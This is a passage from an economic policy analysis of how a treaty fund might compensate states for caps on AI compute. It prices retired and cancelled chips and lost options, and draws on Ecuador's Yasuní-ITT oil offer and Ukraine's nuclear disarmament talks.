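*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes Nvidia's agreement to guarantee the value of nine data-centre buildings in Ohio, up to a combined $105 billion. If a quota drove a tenant with such a guarantee into default, the landlord might collect from both Nvidia and the compute fund, which the Fund's rule against double-counting would forbid. Checking for double payment could be awkward, because a landlord can sell one of these buildings and keep the right to Nvidia's payments.

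The example has to assume figures for power contracts and staff. Twenty megawatts running all year use about 175,000 megawatt-hours, which cost $10.5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. The owner might resell the power for one year at a loss of $20 per megawatt-hour, or have to pay the full bill for five years. The low estimate for staff is $1 million, which covers retraining 50 technicians at $20,000 each. The high estimate is $15 million for 150 people, including redundancy pay.

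| Cost of retiring 10,000 chips | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 167 (three-year life, sold at half price) | 833 (six-year life, destroyed) |
| Buildings | 15 | 285 |
| Power contracts | 4 | 53 |
| Retraining and redundancy | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 187 | 1,186 |

That is about $19,000 to $119,000 a chip. At the highest listed price of $150,000 a chip, the high total would be about $1.6 billion.

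The Fund would then make its usual deductions. If an American cloud company owned 40% of the chips, the high total would fall from $1.19 billion to about $710 million. The Fund would also pay less for chips that mainly serve customers in developed countries. For a state that hosts data centres for foreign companies, those two deductions could remove most of the claim.

### Pricing the 50,000 on order by the cut-off rule

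The cut-off rule excludes capacity installed after the cut-off date, and these chips were never installed. The wording of the list also suggests that they are excluded, since it covers capacity "previously used" to make the chemicals.

The owner would still have to cancel its $5 billion order. Cancellation fees are not on the list, so the Executive Committee would have to agree to add them. If the owner forfeits a 10% deposit, it loses $500 million.

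It might lose nothing. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, 110% more than a year earlier. The cancelled order is less than 5% of that. As long as demand holds, Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else and return the deposit.

### Pricing the same chips by lost profit

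For chips on order, the equivalent of the Fund's payments for lost profit at chemical plants is:

lost profit = N × [(R₁ − C)/(1 + d) + (R₂ − C)/(1 + d)² + … + (R₆ − C)/(1 + d)⁶ − P]

N is the number of chips, R₁ to R₆ are one chip's rents in each of six years, C is its yearly running cost, d is the discount rate and P is the purchase price. The formula subtracts P because the owner never has to buy the chip. If the result is negative, the owner would have lost money on the order and has no claim.

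In late November 2026, renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that customers rented the older A100 for an average of 80% of the time between March and September. If they rent a B300 for the same share of the year, it brings in about $50,400. The example assumes annual running costs of $6,000, with about $1,000 for electricity and the rest for space, repairs and staff. That leaves roughly $44,400.

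The biggest uncertainty is how long rents will stay at that level. Ornn also estimates that the hourly price of a five-year B300 contract is 53.8% of the one-month price. Its figures for contracts of one, three and five years imply that the rent will average 81% of the current rate in the first year, about 51% in the next two, and 43% in the fourth and fifth. The example uses 43% for the sixth year too. Ornn, which sells price data, describes these figures as analysts' indicators rather than prices at which anyone has offered to trade.

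The discount rate depends on who is borrowing. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt because reliable customers back it, while buyers of its ordinary bonds want 15% to 16%.

| Rents over six years | Discount rate | Value of income less running costs, per chip | Lost profit on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall as Ornn's figures imply | 7% | $99,400 | none |
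| Fall as Ornn's figures imply | 16% | $79,800 | none |
| Stay at $7.19 an hour | 7% | $211,600 | $5.6 billion |
| Stay at $7.19 an hour | 16% | $163,600 | $3.2 billion |

In the first row, each chip would have earned almost exactly what it cost. This is roughly what to expect in a competitive market, where a chip's price reflects what buyers think it will earn. The owner gives up $5 billion of chips but keeps the money it would have spent on them, so it loses a large profit only if the compute shortage lasts longer than Ornn's contract prices imply.

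Some market reports would support a much larger claim. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. In the example, the B300 needs more than two years, even at a constant rent. The article gives the nine-month figure alongside a rent of $8.92 an hour for the B200, a slightly older chip. Nine months of continuous use at that rate brings in less than $59,000, so the estimate probably leaves out the cost of the rest of the server.

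The same formula gives a very different answer for the 10,000 chips already installed. Their owner has paid for them and can't cancel for a refund, so P drops out. With five years of life left and a 7% discount rate, each chip would have earned between $89,000 and $182,000, or $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion in total. A fund could pay that amount instead of the hardware loss in the earlier table, but it should not pay both, because the rent would have repaid the purchase price.

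The two rules give these totals for the whole agreement:

| | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring 10,000 chips | 187 | 1,186 |
| Cancelling the order for 50,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Total under the cut-off rule | 187 | 1,686 |
| Lost profit on the 50,000 | 0 | 5,579 |
| Total under the lost-profit rule | 187 | 7,265 |

The low totals are identical because they are based on the assumption that rents will fall. In the high case, the payment under the lost-profit rule is more than four times as large for the same chips. Neither total includes future gains from AI that nobody can yet forecast.

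### What the state would have bought anyway

A claim for chips on order is only as strong as the commitment to buy them. If a $10,000 deposit could support a claim for the lost profit at constant rents, $112,000 a chip, a state would have a strong incentive to double its order as soon as talks began.

An honest plan can be just as misleading. In December 2026, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cited brokers who said AI companies had rented more compute than they needed and were trying to resell it. If a treaty had cancelled those contracts a few months earlier, the companies could have sincerely claimed to be losing capacity they needed.

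Orders can also fail for reasons unrelated to the buyer. Ten days after the American export rule of 16 November, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. An order from one of those countries would have looked firm in early November.

### Chips that age in years

A chemical plant can run for decades, so one closure payment can cover the whole period in which it would have competed with substitutes. With a six-year life, the 10,000 retired chips would have gone out of use in about 2031. Over a 20-year quota, their owner would otherwise have replaced them three times, with chips that nobody has designed yet.

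The payer could reasonably offer five years of compensation, since the retired chips would have lasted only that long. The state would then be bound for another 15 years without compensation. If it also asked to be paid for every later replacement, both sides would need to forecast chip prices and rents into the 2040s.

Even the six years are uncertain. Ornn estimates that renting an A100 on a five-year contract costs 80% of the one-month rate, although the chip will be more than 11 years old when the contract ends. Older chips can still run many AI models cheaply. If a B300 stayed useful for as long, its owner could claim more years of rent.

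A quota that counts chips would also loosen over time. If each new generation is twice as fast, then after two rounds of replacement the state's 40,000 chips would be four times as fast as the originals, and the state would still be receiving money for the restriction. A quota set in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but the number of chips the state could own would then shrink with every upgrade, and it could ask for more money each time.

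### A cap that moves the prices

The calculation so far uses market prices from a world without a treaty. A single small state could sell 10,000 chips without affecting those prices. If many countries accepted quotas at once, they would all be selling used chips, and every likely buyer would be at its own limit. Resale value would collapse, and the low estimate of the hardware loss would no longer be realistic.

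Rents would probably rise, because customers would be competing for less compute. At current rates, the 10,000 retired chips would have earned about $444 million a year after running costs. If rents rose by 22%, the remaining 40,000 would earn that much extra, and their owners would lose no income. The Fund deducts savings from its grants, so a payer could ask to deduct this gain as well. The state could object that its own hospitals and businesses were paying the higher rents.

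The November rule suggests how quickly a restriction can split a market. Freedom Bunker reports that B300 rents in China rose by almost 10% between mid-November and early December, while the American rate fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. The gap in purchase prices was wider, with a B300 server costing about $3 million on China's grey market, or $375,000 a chip. Much of that gap existed before the rule, but it shows the problem with compensating owners at local prices. A payer would be unlikely to want to reimburse smugglers' prices, especially if its own export controls had caused them.

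### Fixing the baseline

To limit inflated claims, the Fund's Committee chose a cut-off date that had already passed. A compute treaty could do the same by counting only chips that a state owned or had ordered on a date before anyone proposed the quota. But stocks of AI chips change quickly. All the installed chips in the example are a year old, so a date 18 months in the past would reduce the state's claim to zero, including its claim for the 10,000 chips it must retire. Such a date would also favour countries that built early over those just beginning.

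Auditors could instead check whether each buyer has the power and financing for its order. A signed contract proves little, but 50,000 B300s need about 100 megawatts of power, and a grid connection of that size is hard to fake. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that Nvidia already makes its commitments to smaller cloud companies conditional on their securing financing for the equipment. If auditors found power and financing for only 20,000 of the 50,000 chips, the highest claim for lost profit would fall from $5.6 billion to $2.2 billion. This audit would have caught a last-minute order, but not a well-funded plan that its owner would later have regretted.

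A published index could settle the argument over rents. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for renting four Nvidia chip models, including the B300, in the United States. An index would also let the fund pay in yearly instalments without guessing six years of rents. In the example, the owner would need about $27,000 a year per chip: $21,000 to recover the chip's price with 7% interest and $6,000 for running costs. The fund could pay whatever the chip would have earned above that amount. At a rent of $7.19 an hour, it would pay about $23,400 a chip, or $1.2 billion a year for all 50,000. If the rent fell below about $3.85 an hour, the fund would owe nothing that year.

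Yearly payments would protect the payer from fixing the full amount when rents are at their peak. Waters reports that SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by as much as 35% in November 2026. If the B300's rent fell by 35% and stayed there, the lost profit would drop by three-quarters, from $5.6 billion to $1.4 billion, because the purchase price and running costs would stay the same.

But the indexes differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that one measure of H100 rents, based on transactions, was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. If the B300's rent were uncertain by the same 29%, the high estimate of lost profit would rise to about $9 billion. Ornn's figure of $8.92 for a B200 is also higher than the $7.19 that another tracker, Liquid Compute, gives for the more powerful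 B300. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* notes that American regulators have not yet approved any futures contracts on compute and are asking whether it is standardised enough to trade.

A rental index may also be the wrong measure for companies that run their own AI services. These companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Nvidia's finance chief said token prices had fallen almost 60% since May. A company could therefore claim compensation based on rising rents while its income per token was falling.

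The cap itself would probably also raise the rents that an index tracks, because less compute would be available. The fund would then overpay. Setting the rents before the treaty takes effect avoids this but again requires a forecast.

### How large the payments would be

Paying one country the low total of $187 million would take more than a quarter of the Fund's $695 million for 2027–2029. The high total under the cut-off rule is about $1.7 billion, almost the same as the upper estimate, reported in allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, of what all developing countries need from the Fund over those three years. The high total under the lost-profit rule is $7.3 billion, well above all the funding the Fund had approved by the end of 2025.

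These sums are much smaller than the industry's own spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) totaled the four companies' capital spending plans after their first-quarter results. At $725 billion a year, they spend the Fund's three-year budget in less than nine hours and $7.3 billion in less than four days. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, raised their plans in July.

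Governments would pay the $7.3 billion, though. The Fund limits any one country's share to 22%. If the United States paid that share, it would owe $1.6 billion, almost 14 times its assessment for 2024–2026.

The example is also tiny compared with what a serious treaty would cover. Its 60,000 forgone chips are about 0.3% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimated to exist. At the same cost per chip, retiring a tenth of the world's stock would take $38 billion to $240 billion, not counting any payment for chips on order. The true cost would be lower if owners gave up older chips, and higher if so many owners sold at once that there were no buyers for the used chips.

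## Lost economic options and Ecuador's request for payment to leave oil underground

The price of retired and cancelled chips leaves out projects that a state has not yet decided on. A long-lasting quota also rules out these projects, a few of which might have been extremely profitable. If economists agree on the odds, they can easily calculate the projects' option value, which is the value of being able to decide on them later.

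### The value of waiting

Suppose a state could build a national AI cluster for $10 billion. In two years it will be clear whether the cluster is worth $40 billion or only $4 billion, and the state puts the chance of the higher figure at 25%. Building now is worth

(0.25 × 40) + (0.75 × 4) − 10 = $3 billion.

If the state waits, it will build only after good news, so it avoids losing $6 billion after bad news. Waiting is worth

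0.25 × (40 − 10) = $7.5 billion.

The $4.5 billion difference is the option value. The calculation leaves out discounting and assumes that the cluster will still cost $10 billion in two years and that no rival will have taken its customers.

A quota that permanently forbids the cluster takes away the full value of waiting, which depends heavily on the odds:

| Chance that the cluster is worth $40 billion | Building now ($ billion) | Waiting to decide ($ billion) | Option value ($ billion) |
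|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 |

At 10%, building now would lose money, so an assessor who counts only expected profit would offer nothing, even though the state would be giving up something worth $3 billion. The lost-profit formula for chips on order has the same flaw, because it sets the claim at zero whenever the chips look likely to lose money.

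If the payer thinks a project had a 10% chance of success and the state thinks it had a 50% chance, their prices differ by a factor of five. Invoices and grid connections can show what an owner planned to build, but not how likely the project was to succeed.

### Estimates of the return to more compute

Economists' estimates for AI differ by much more than a factor of five. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made one of the best-known sceptical estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks in the United States and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI makes the automated tasks about 14% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.66% over the decade.

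Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic reached a far higher figure in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had the company's Claude model estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. They calculated that if the whole economy adopted such tools over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, or almost 20% over the decade. Their measure of productivity differs from Acemoglu's, which explains some of the gap. They also work for the company that sells Claude, and their estimate leaves out the time people spend checking its work afterwards.

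Neither estimate accounts for future improvements in AI models. Acemoglu relied on experiments with early tools, and AI has improved a great deal since then. A compute quota would mainly restrict future systems, so an estimate based on existing ones could miss most of the loss.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) comes closer to what a compute fund would need. It assumes that more compute lets AI perform a larger share of human tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. Under many of its settings, the gains justify investing far more than AI companies were spending at the time. But that result depends on how much compute it would take to automate most work, which nobody knows.

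All three studies deal with whole economies, but a payer would need to know how much one state would lose by having less compute than it wanted. The loss could be small if the state's businesses can still buy AI services from abroad.

### Ecuador's offer

Ecuador once sought payment for a promise not to extract oil of uncertain value from the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields. The fields lie partly beneath Yasuní National Park in the Amazon, where one hectare can hold more tree species than are native to North America. At least two Indigenous groups live in the park in voluntary isolation.

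In 2007 President Rafael Correa told the United Nations General Assembly that Ecuador would leave the fields' 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves, underground indefinitely. In return he wanted at least $3.6 billion from other countries, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

*Sell the oil deposits!* (Bucaram, Fernandez and Grijalva, 2016) sets out the assumptions behind the sum. Ecuador's planners expected to produce 36 million barrels a year for 25 years, sell them at $32 each and spend $12 a barrel on production, for a profit of $720 million a year. At a discount rate of 9%, 25 years of that profit is worth about $7.1 billion, close to the official $7.2 billion. Ecuador asked for half and presented the other half as its own contribution.

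Sources disagree about what the $3.6 billion represented. The contract for contributors, UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, calls for at least half of the revenue the government would have received. Bucaram and colleagues at one point treat the sum as the government's entire share, with the rest going to others. PBS (2013) described it as half the market price of the oil, which cannot be right, since 846 million barrels would have sold for about $27 billion even at $32 each.

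The oil price of $32 a barrel was the weakest assumption. It was close to the $35 in Ecuador's 2007 budget, but the main American oil price had passed $60 by the time Ecuador launched the plan. At $60 a barrel, with everything else unchanged, the oil would have been worth about $17 billion. That estimate is somewhat too high, because Ecuador's heavy crude sells at a discount.

Bucaram and colleagues recalculated the value as of August 2013, using higher production costs and an initial investment of $5.5 billion. They put the government's share at $6.9 billion to $16.1 billion, depending on the oil price and the discount rate. In their simulations, the chance that it was worth less than $3.6 billion was under 0.05%.

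That was overconfident, because the simulations assumed long-run prices of roughly $70 to $90 a barrel, and by early 2016 the American price had dropped below $30. The planners of 2007 had set the price too low for the years that followed, and the economists' figures for 2013 soon looked too high. These errors occurred even though oil trades every day and Ecuador had a fair idea of how much it owned, advantages that forecasters of AI profits lack.

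### What governments pledged and paid

UNDP opened a trust fund for the contributions in August 2010, three years after Correa's speech. Ecuador planned to spend the money on renewable energy, conservation and social programmes, and hoped to collect the full sum by 2023.

By the end of 2012 the fund had received $6.5 million from 18 contributors, according to UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013). Italy had promised the most, $43.98 million through a debt swap, but only the first instalment had arrived. Companies and private citizens gave too, some as little as $2.

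Newspapers reported much larger totals, partly because Ecuador counted help that never went through the fund. In August 2012 its negotiators said they had raised more than $117 million. Of this, $5.45 million was in the account and $50.75 million was technical cooperation provided separately.

Bucaram and colleagues put the final totals at $336 million pledged and $13.3 million delivered, or 9% and 0.4% of the target. Ecuador's fundraising team had spent $7.3 million, more than half the amount delivered.

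Correa cancelled the offer on 15 August 2013 and blamed other countries. "We weren't asking for charity," he said in a televised speech, according to PBS.

### Why payers held back

Germany's parliament endorsed the plan in 2008, but its development ministry refused to contribute. Gudrun Kopp, a senior official there, told the German broadcaster DW, "We don't pay for not drilling for oil." The ministry feared that other countries with oil, gas or gold would ask for similar payments. American officials had worried about a similar precedent when they opposed the Multilateral Fund in 1990.

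According to Martin and Scholz in *Ecuador’s Yasuní-ITT Initiative*, the price worried donors because payments based on forgone income can become enormous when the asset is a fossil fuel. Programmes that paid for protecting forests competed for the same money, and Germany moved its support to one of them.

The ministry also doubted that the promise would last. Each large contributor received an interest-free certificate, and Ecuador would refund its face value if it ever decided to drill. DW reported that Dirk Niebel, the development minister, thought this would not stop a future government from drilling. According to El Comercio, he also questioned whether donors should accept Ecuadorian state debt as security and mentioned Argentina's record. Ecuador had itself defaulted on foreign bonds in December 2008.

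Even a reliable refund would have done little to deter Ecuador from drilling. Suppose donors had paid the full $3.6 billion and the oil was later worth $10.5 billion to the government, the middle estimate for 2013. Ecuador could have returned the money, drilled and ended up $6.9 billion better off than if it had kept the payments and left the oil underground. It would also have had an interest-free loan in the meantime. A compute treaty that only required a state to return its payments would have the same weakness, and the state would be most tempted to leave when AI had become most valuable.

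Correa made the doubts worse by talking openly about a "Plan B" to drill if the money did not arrive. In March 2010, five months before the trust fund opened, he announced that the government would begin applying for drilling licences. Martin and Scholz argue that these preparations discouraged contributors.

But without a Plan B to drill, the donors would have had little to pay for. Bucaram and colleagues note that Yasuní was already a protected area, so Ecuador was in a sense selling conservation its own laws required. Signs that it would drill strengthened its claim to compensation but also made its promise to leave the oil underground less credible. A state negotiating a compute quota would be in the same position if it ordered more chips during the talks.

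Ecuador based its price on oil profits but offered donors a reduction of 407 million tonnes in carbon dioxide emissions. The price of $3.6 billion came to less than $9 a tonne, which looked cheap in 2009, when credits from climate projects in developing countries sold for about $16. From 2011 the price of such credits collapsed while oil stayed expensive. No carbon market accepted Ecuador's certificates, and other producers could have replaced any oil Ecuador left underground.

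Payers under a compute treaty would likewise be buying safety, while the recipient would be giving up income. If evidence showed that advanced AI was less dangerous than expected, payers might offer less, even though the recipient would still lose the same income.

### Drilling and the 2023 referendum

Ecuador's National Assembly approved drilling in 2013. The state invested about $2 billion, and the fields began producing in 2016, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026). Campaigners collected signatures for a referendum, but the electoral authorities rejected many of them, and the legal dispute lasted almost a decade.

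The vote finally took place on 20 August 2023. Of those who voted yes or no, 58.95% wanted to leave the remaining oil in the ground. The fields were then producing about 55,000 barrels a day and earning the state roughly $1.2 billion a year.

The Constitutional Court had given the government one year to dismantle the installations. The government said that closing them so quickly would be unsafe and adopted a five-year plan. It closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024 (Morales, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*, 2024). In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to stop extracting the oil, but output held steady for the rest of the year (Human Rights Watch, *Ecuador*, 2026).

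Infobae's *Una falla en un fusible paralizó 161 pozos* (2026) reports that the fields still produced 39,852 barrels on 5 September 2026. That was only 28% less than at the time of the vote.

Niebel's concern about future governments looks reasonable, since a referendum and two courts had not stopped the drilling three years later. A contract with foreign donors might not have stopped it either. The donors never tested this, because they paid less than 1% of the price, and Ecuador might have behaved differently with $3.6 billion to lose.

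### Payments that depend on how AI turns out

Bucaram and colleagues proposed that, instead of paying the fixed sum, a group of countries buy or lease the right to extract the oil and then leave it underground. The price would follow the oil market, and the parties could renegotiate it every year. Because these countries would hold the drilling rights, Ecuador could not simply decide to drill, although a future government might still seize the rights.

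A compute fund could make a similar promise. In the cluster example, it could pay the state nothing at first, then $30 billion, the profit the state would have made, if such clusters turn out to be worth $40 billion. A payer who believes the odds of this are 10% expects to pay $3 billion, and a state that believes they are 50% expects to receive $15 billion, so both can sign without agreeing on the odds.

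It is hard to find out what the cluster would have been worth. Ecuador's oil has a market price even while it stays underground, but if a treaty stops everyone from training larger models, nobody learns how valuable those models would have been. The fund could use the income of permitted AI services instead, but that might be a poor guide to the value of the systems the treaty prevents. If some countries stay outside the treaty, the fund could learn the value from their results, but by then the state would already be behind them.

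Payers would also want a limit on what they could owe. In the example, a $15 billion limit would halve the payment in the only case where the state receives anything. Without a limit, governments would get the largest bills when they had the strongest reason to dispute them, though a country whose own AI industry had done well could more easily afford its share.

### Short terms with new prices

Frequent renegotiation would make some of these forecasts unnecessary. A two-year quota would cost the state in the example very little, because it was better off waiting two years anyway. After that, it could build the cluster or accept a new payment.

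The state would want $30 billion to renew the quota if the news were good, and would need no payment for the cluster if it were bad. With a 25% chance of good news, the average payment is $7.5 billion, the same amount a permanent restriction should have cost at the start. Repricing moves the risk from the state to the payer, but doesn't make the option cheaper on average.

Those bills could change quickly. The average price of Ecuador's crude rose from $53.10 a barrel in January 2026 to $93.11 in May, according to Infobae's *Ecuador registró su menor producción petrolera del año* (2026). If production cost $15 a barrel, as Bucaram and colleagues assumed for 2013, the profit on each barrel roughly doubled in four months. A donor paying for 40,000 barrels a day would have owed about $560 million a year at January's profit and $1.1 billion at May's.

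The greater danger for a safety treaty is that the payers refuse the new price. The restriction would then lapse just after everyone had learned that larger AI systems were extremely valuable, and perhaps extremely powerful. A long agreement prevents this only if the state still complies after the value has risen.

### Whether consent is enough

A payer might argue that these calculations are unnecessary. The Multilateral Fund pays *agreed* incremental costs, so a compute fund would only have to find a sum that the state accepts. Ecuador's case partly supports this argument. Its government offered to leave the oil underground for half of what it expected to earn, and its voters later chose to leave it there for nothing, but both cared about the forest as well as the money.

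A state might also accept a lower payment for a compute quota because it fears advanced AI or wants its rivals to accept limits too. A state that thought the cluster carried a serious risk of disaster at home would value the option to build it less.

But a payment large enough to persuade a state to sign an agreement may not be enough to persuade it to stay. Bucaram and colleagues calculated that $3.6 billion would have matched the income from drilling at an oil price between about $37 and $47 a barrel, depending on the discount rate. From June 2007 to August 2013, the American oil price was below that level less than 5% of the time, so Ecuador would have had a financial reason to withdraw in almost every month of its offer.

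Consent also depends on what the state can afford. A poor country might give the cluster a 50% chance of success but be unable to borrow the $10 billion to build it. It could then accept $4 billion for an option that a richer country would not sell for less than $15 billion. Under the Fund's rule, the $4 billion would count as an agreed price, even though the country accepted so little largely because it could not borrow.

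## Lost military options and Ukraine's payment for its warheads

A cluster that helps an army plan strikes or break into enemy networks gives it an advantage only if the other side has nothing as good. Ecuador's oil, by contrast, would have earned about the same amount whether or not Peru kept drilling.

### A contest between two states

Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) popularised a simple formula for rivalries of this kind. Tullock was writing about lobbyists competing for government favours, but the formula also works for compute:

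share of the prize = own compute ÷ (own compute + rival's compute)

The prize, V, is whatever the two states are competing for, such as influence over a region. The share can also stand for a state's chance of winning the whole prize.

| State's compute | Rival's compute | State's share | Change for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1/2 | none |
| 50 | 50 | 1/2 | none |
| 50 | 100 | 1/3 | loses V/6 |

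If both states cut equally, neither gains or loses, so on this measure neither needs compensation, however much its army values compute. If only one cuts, it loses V/6 and its rival gains V/6.

That loss depends on how decisive compute is. If shares depended on the square of each state's compute, the state in the last row would keep a fifth of the prize and lose 0.3V, almost twice as much. Nobody has measured which assumption fits AI better.

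Equal cuts can also hurt the states that make them if a third state stays out. If three states have 100 each, each gets a third of the prize. If two of them cut to 50, those two get a quarter each and the outsider gets half.

Cheating also gives a state a larger advantage after a deep cut. If two states have 100 chips each, hiding another 10 raises one state's share from 50% to 52.4%, but if they have 50 each, it raises that share to 54.5%. A treaty with low quotas would therefore need better inspectors than one with high quotas, even though there would be fewer declared chips to count.

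### What Washington and Beijing say about compute

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says advanced compute enables "novel military capabilities" as well as economic benefits, and treats keeping it from adversaries as a matter of national security. It also recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Such agreements would give the department the option to use civilian chips, so a quota on commercial data centres would also reduce the compute available to the military in an emergency.

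In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, on condition that buyers did not use the chips for military purposes. Treasury Secretary Bessent later relied on a similar view of compute when he defended the American lead.

Chinese officials have said less about the military value of their own chips. China's Ministry of Commerce has accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to justify its export controls. But in October 2025 the ministry announced a similar control, a case-by-case review of rare earth exports to buyers who wanted them for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended the rule for a year in November. The Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan, also from October 2025, call for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces.

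None of these statements includes an estimate of what the compute is worth to an army, but they suggest that both governments would expect a treaty to account for that value.

### A price that suits both sides

Suppose that the prize is worth 1,000 and that only one state cuts its compute, from 100 to 50. Its military loss, L, is a sixth of the prize, or about 167. Both states also gain something, R, because less compute lowers the risk of an AI disaster that would harm them both. If R is 50, the state that cuts needs at least 167 − 50 = 117. Its rival gains 167 in the contest and 50 in safety, so it would pay up to 217. In general, both sides benefit if

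L − R < payment < L + R.

The gap between the two limits is always 2R, or 100 here, however large the prize is. One side's military loss is the other's gain, so the deal is worthwhile only because it lowers risk. If R were zero, 167 would be the only possible price, and neither state would have a reason to make the deal.

The formula also suggests that the rival has the most reason to pay, because it gains the most. A neutral country gains only the 50 in safety, less than the 117 the state needs. Three neutral countries would together gain enough to justify the payment, but each would prefer that the other two pay. If a compute fund copied the Multilateral Fund's income-based scale, contributions would not depend on who had gained a military advantage.

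### How the bargain can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. His main answers were that states have private information they have reason to misrepresent, and that they cannot always trust each other to keep a bargain. Both problems also arise when states are paid for military restraint.

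In the example, the payer values the prize at 1,000 and will pay up to 217. If the state that has to cut values the prize at 2,000, it expects to lose 333 and won't accept less than 283. The deal fails, although both sides would have gained if they had agreed on either value. The state can't easily prove its figure without revealing what its army planned to do with the compute, and the payer knows that the state would claim a high figure even if its real one were low. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can ensure that every worthwhile sale happens unless an outsider adds money.

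Cash creates another problem because the recipient can spend it on other weapons. Suppose the state receives 150 and spends part of it on drones worth as much in the contest as 25 units of compute. Its share recovers from 33% to 43%, and the rival's military gain falls from 167 to 71. If the rival had expected this, it would have paid no more than 121.

A rule against buying weapons with the payment would not help much. If the money pays for hospitals that the government would have built anyway, the government can move its own hospital budget to the army. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler estimated in 2007 that development aid was inadvertently financing about 40% of military spending in Africa. The Multilateral Fund has had little reason to worry about this, since its grants replace civilian goods and are small compared with any defence budget.

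The last obstacle is that neither side can guarantee it will keep the deal later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargains break down when power is about to shift quickly, because the side that becomes stronger can't commit to keeping the old terms. After a one-sided cut, the rival has two-thirds of the prize and could stop paying or demand more. Paying everything in advance moves the risk to the rival, since the state could take the money and rebuild its clusters a few years later. Ukraine and the countries paying it faced all of these problems in the 1990s, when Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons.

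### What Ukraine asked for

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, roughly 4,500 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. They made up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. About 1,900 were strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers, and the rest were shorter-range tactical weapons.

Ukraine sent the tactical weapons to Russia by May 1992, before it had secured any payment for them. It then took a harder line on the strategic warheads. According to *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, who took part in the negotiations as an American diplomat, Ukraine wanted security guarantees and the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which Russia could dilute into reactor fuel. It also wanted help with the cost of destroying the missiles, silos and bombers, and a say in how and where this happened.

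Ukraine's claim to the uranium depended on owning it. The Ukrainian Foreign Ministry's *On a comprehensive solution for a wide range of issues* (1993), written during talks with Russia, states that Ukraine owned every component of the weapons, including the tactical ones it had already sent away. Yet it also says that Ukraine did not control the use of the warheads and did not intend to. Russia replied that it owned all the warheads as the Soviet Union's only successor. It was willing to discuss payment for the strategic warheads if Ukraine accepted that claim, but considered the tactical ones a closed matter.

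Ukrainian officials knew that keeping the weapons would be difficult, because senior missile officers had explained to them soon after independence what a Ukrainian nuclear force would need. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. The force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government never mentioned the officers' review in public, and Pifer suggests that it may have feared weakening its position in the talks. If so, Ukraine was hiding the low value it placed on keeping the weapons, as Fearon's theory would predict.

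In 1992 Ukraine's prime minister, Leonid Kuchma, said that disarming would take "billions of dollars that Ukraine does not have", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). A year later President Leonid Kravchuk asked the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, for billions of dollars and for help defending Ukraine against Russia. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Leader Tells U.S. He Wants to Dump Atom Arms* (1993) reports that Christopher announced $330 million in new aid.

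Ukraine's parliament toughened the country's terms further in November 1993, when it approved an arms-reduction treaty on conditions under which Ukraine would eliminate only 42% of the warheads. Neither Washington nor Moscow accepted these conditions, but the vote let Kravchuk tell foreign visitors that parliament might reject a deal that offered Ukraine too little. Pifer later asked a former senior official whether the government and parliament had coordinated their roles, and the official avoided the question.

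### What Ukraine received

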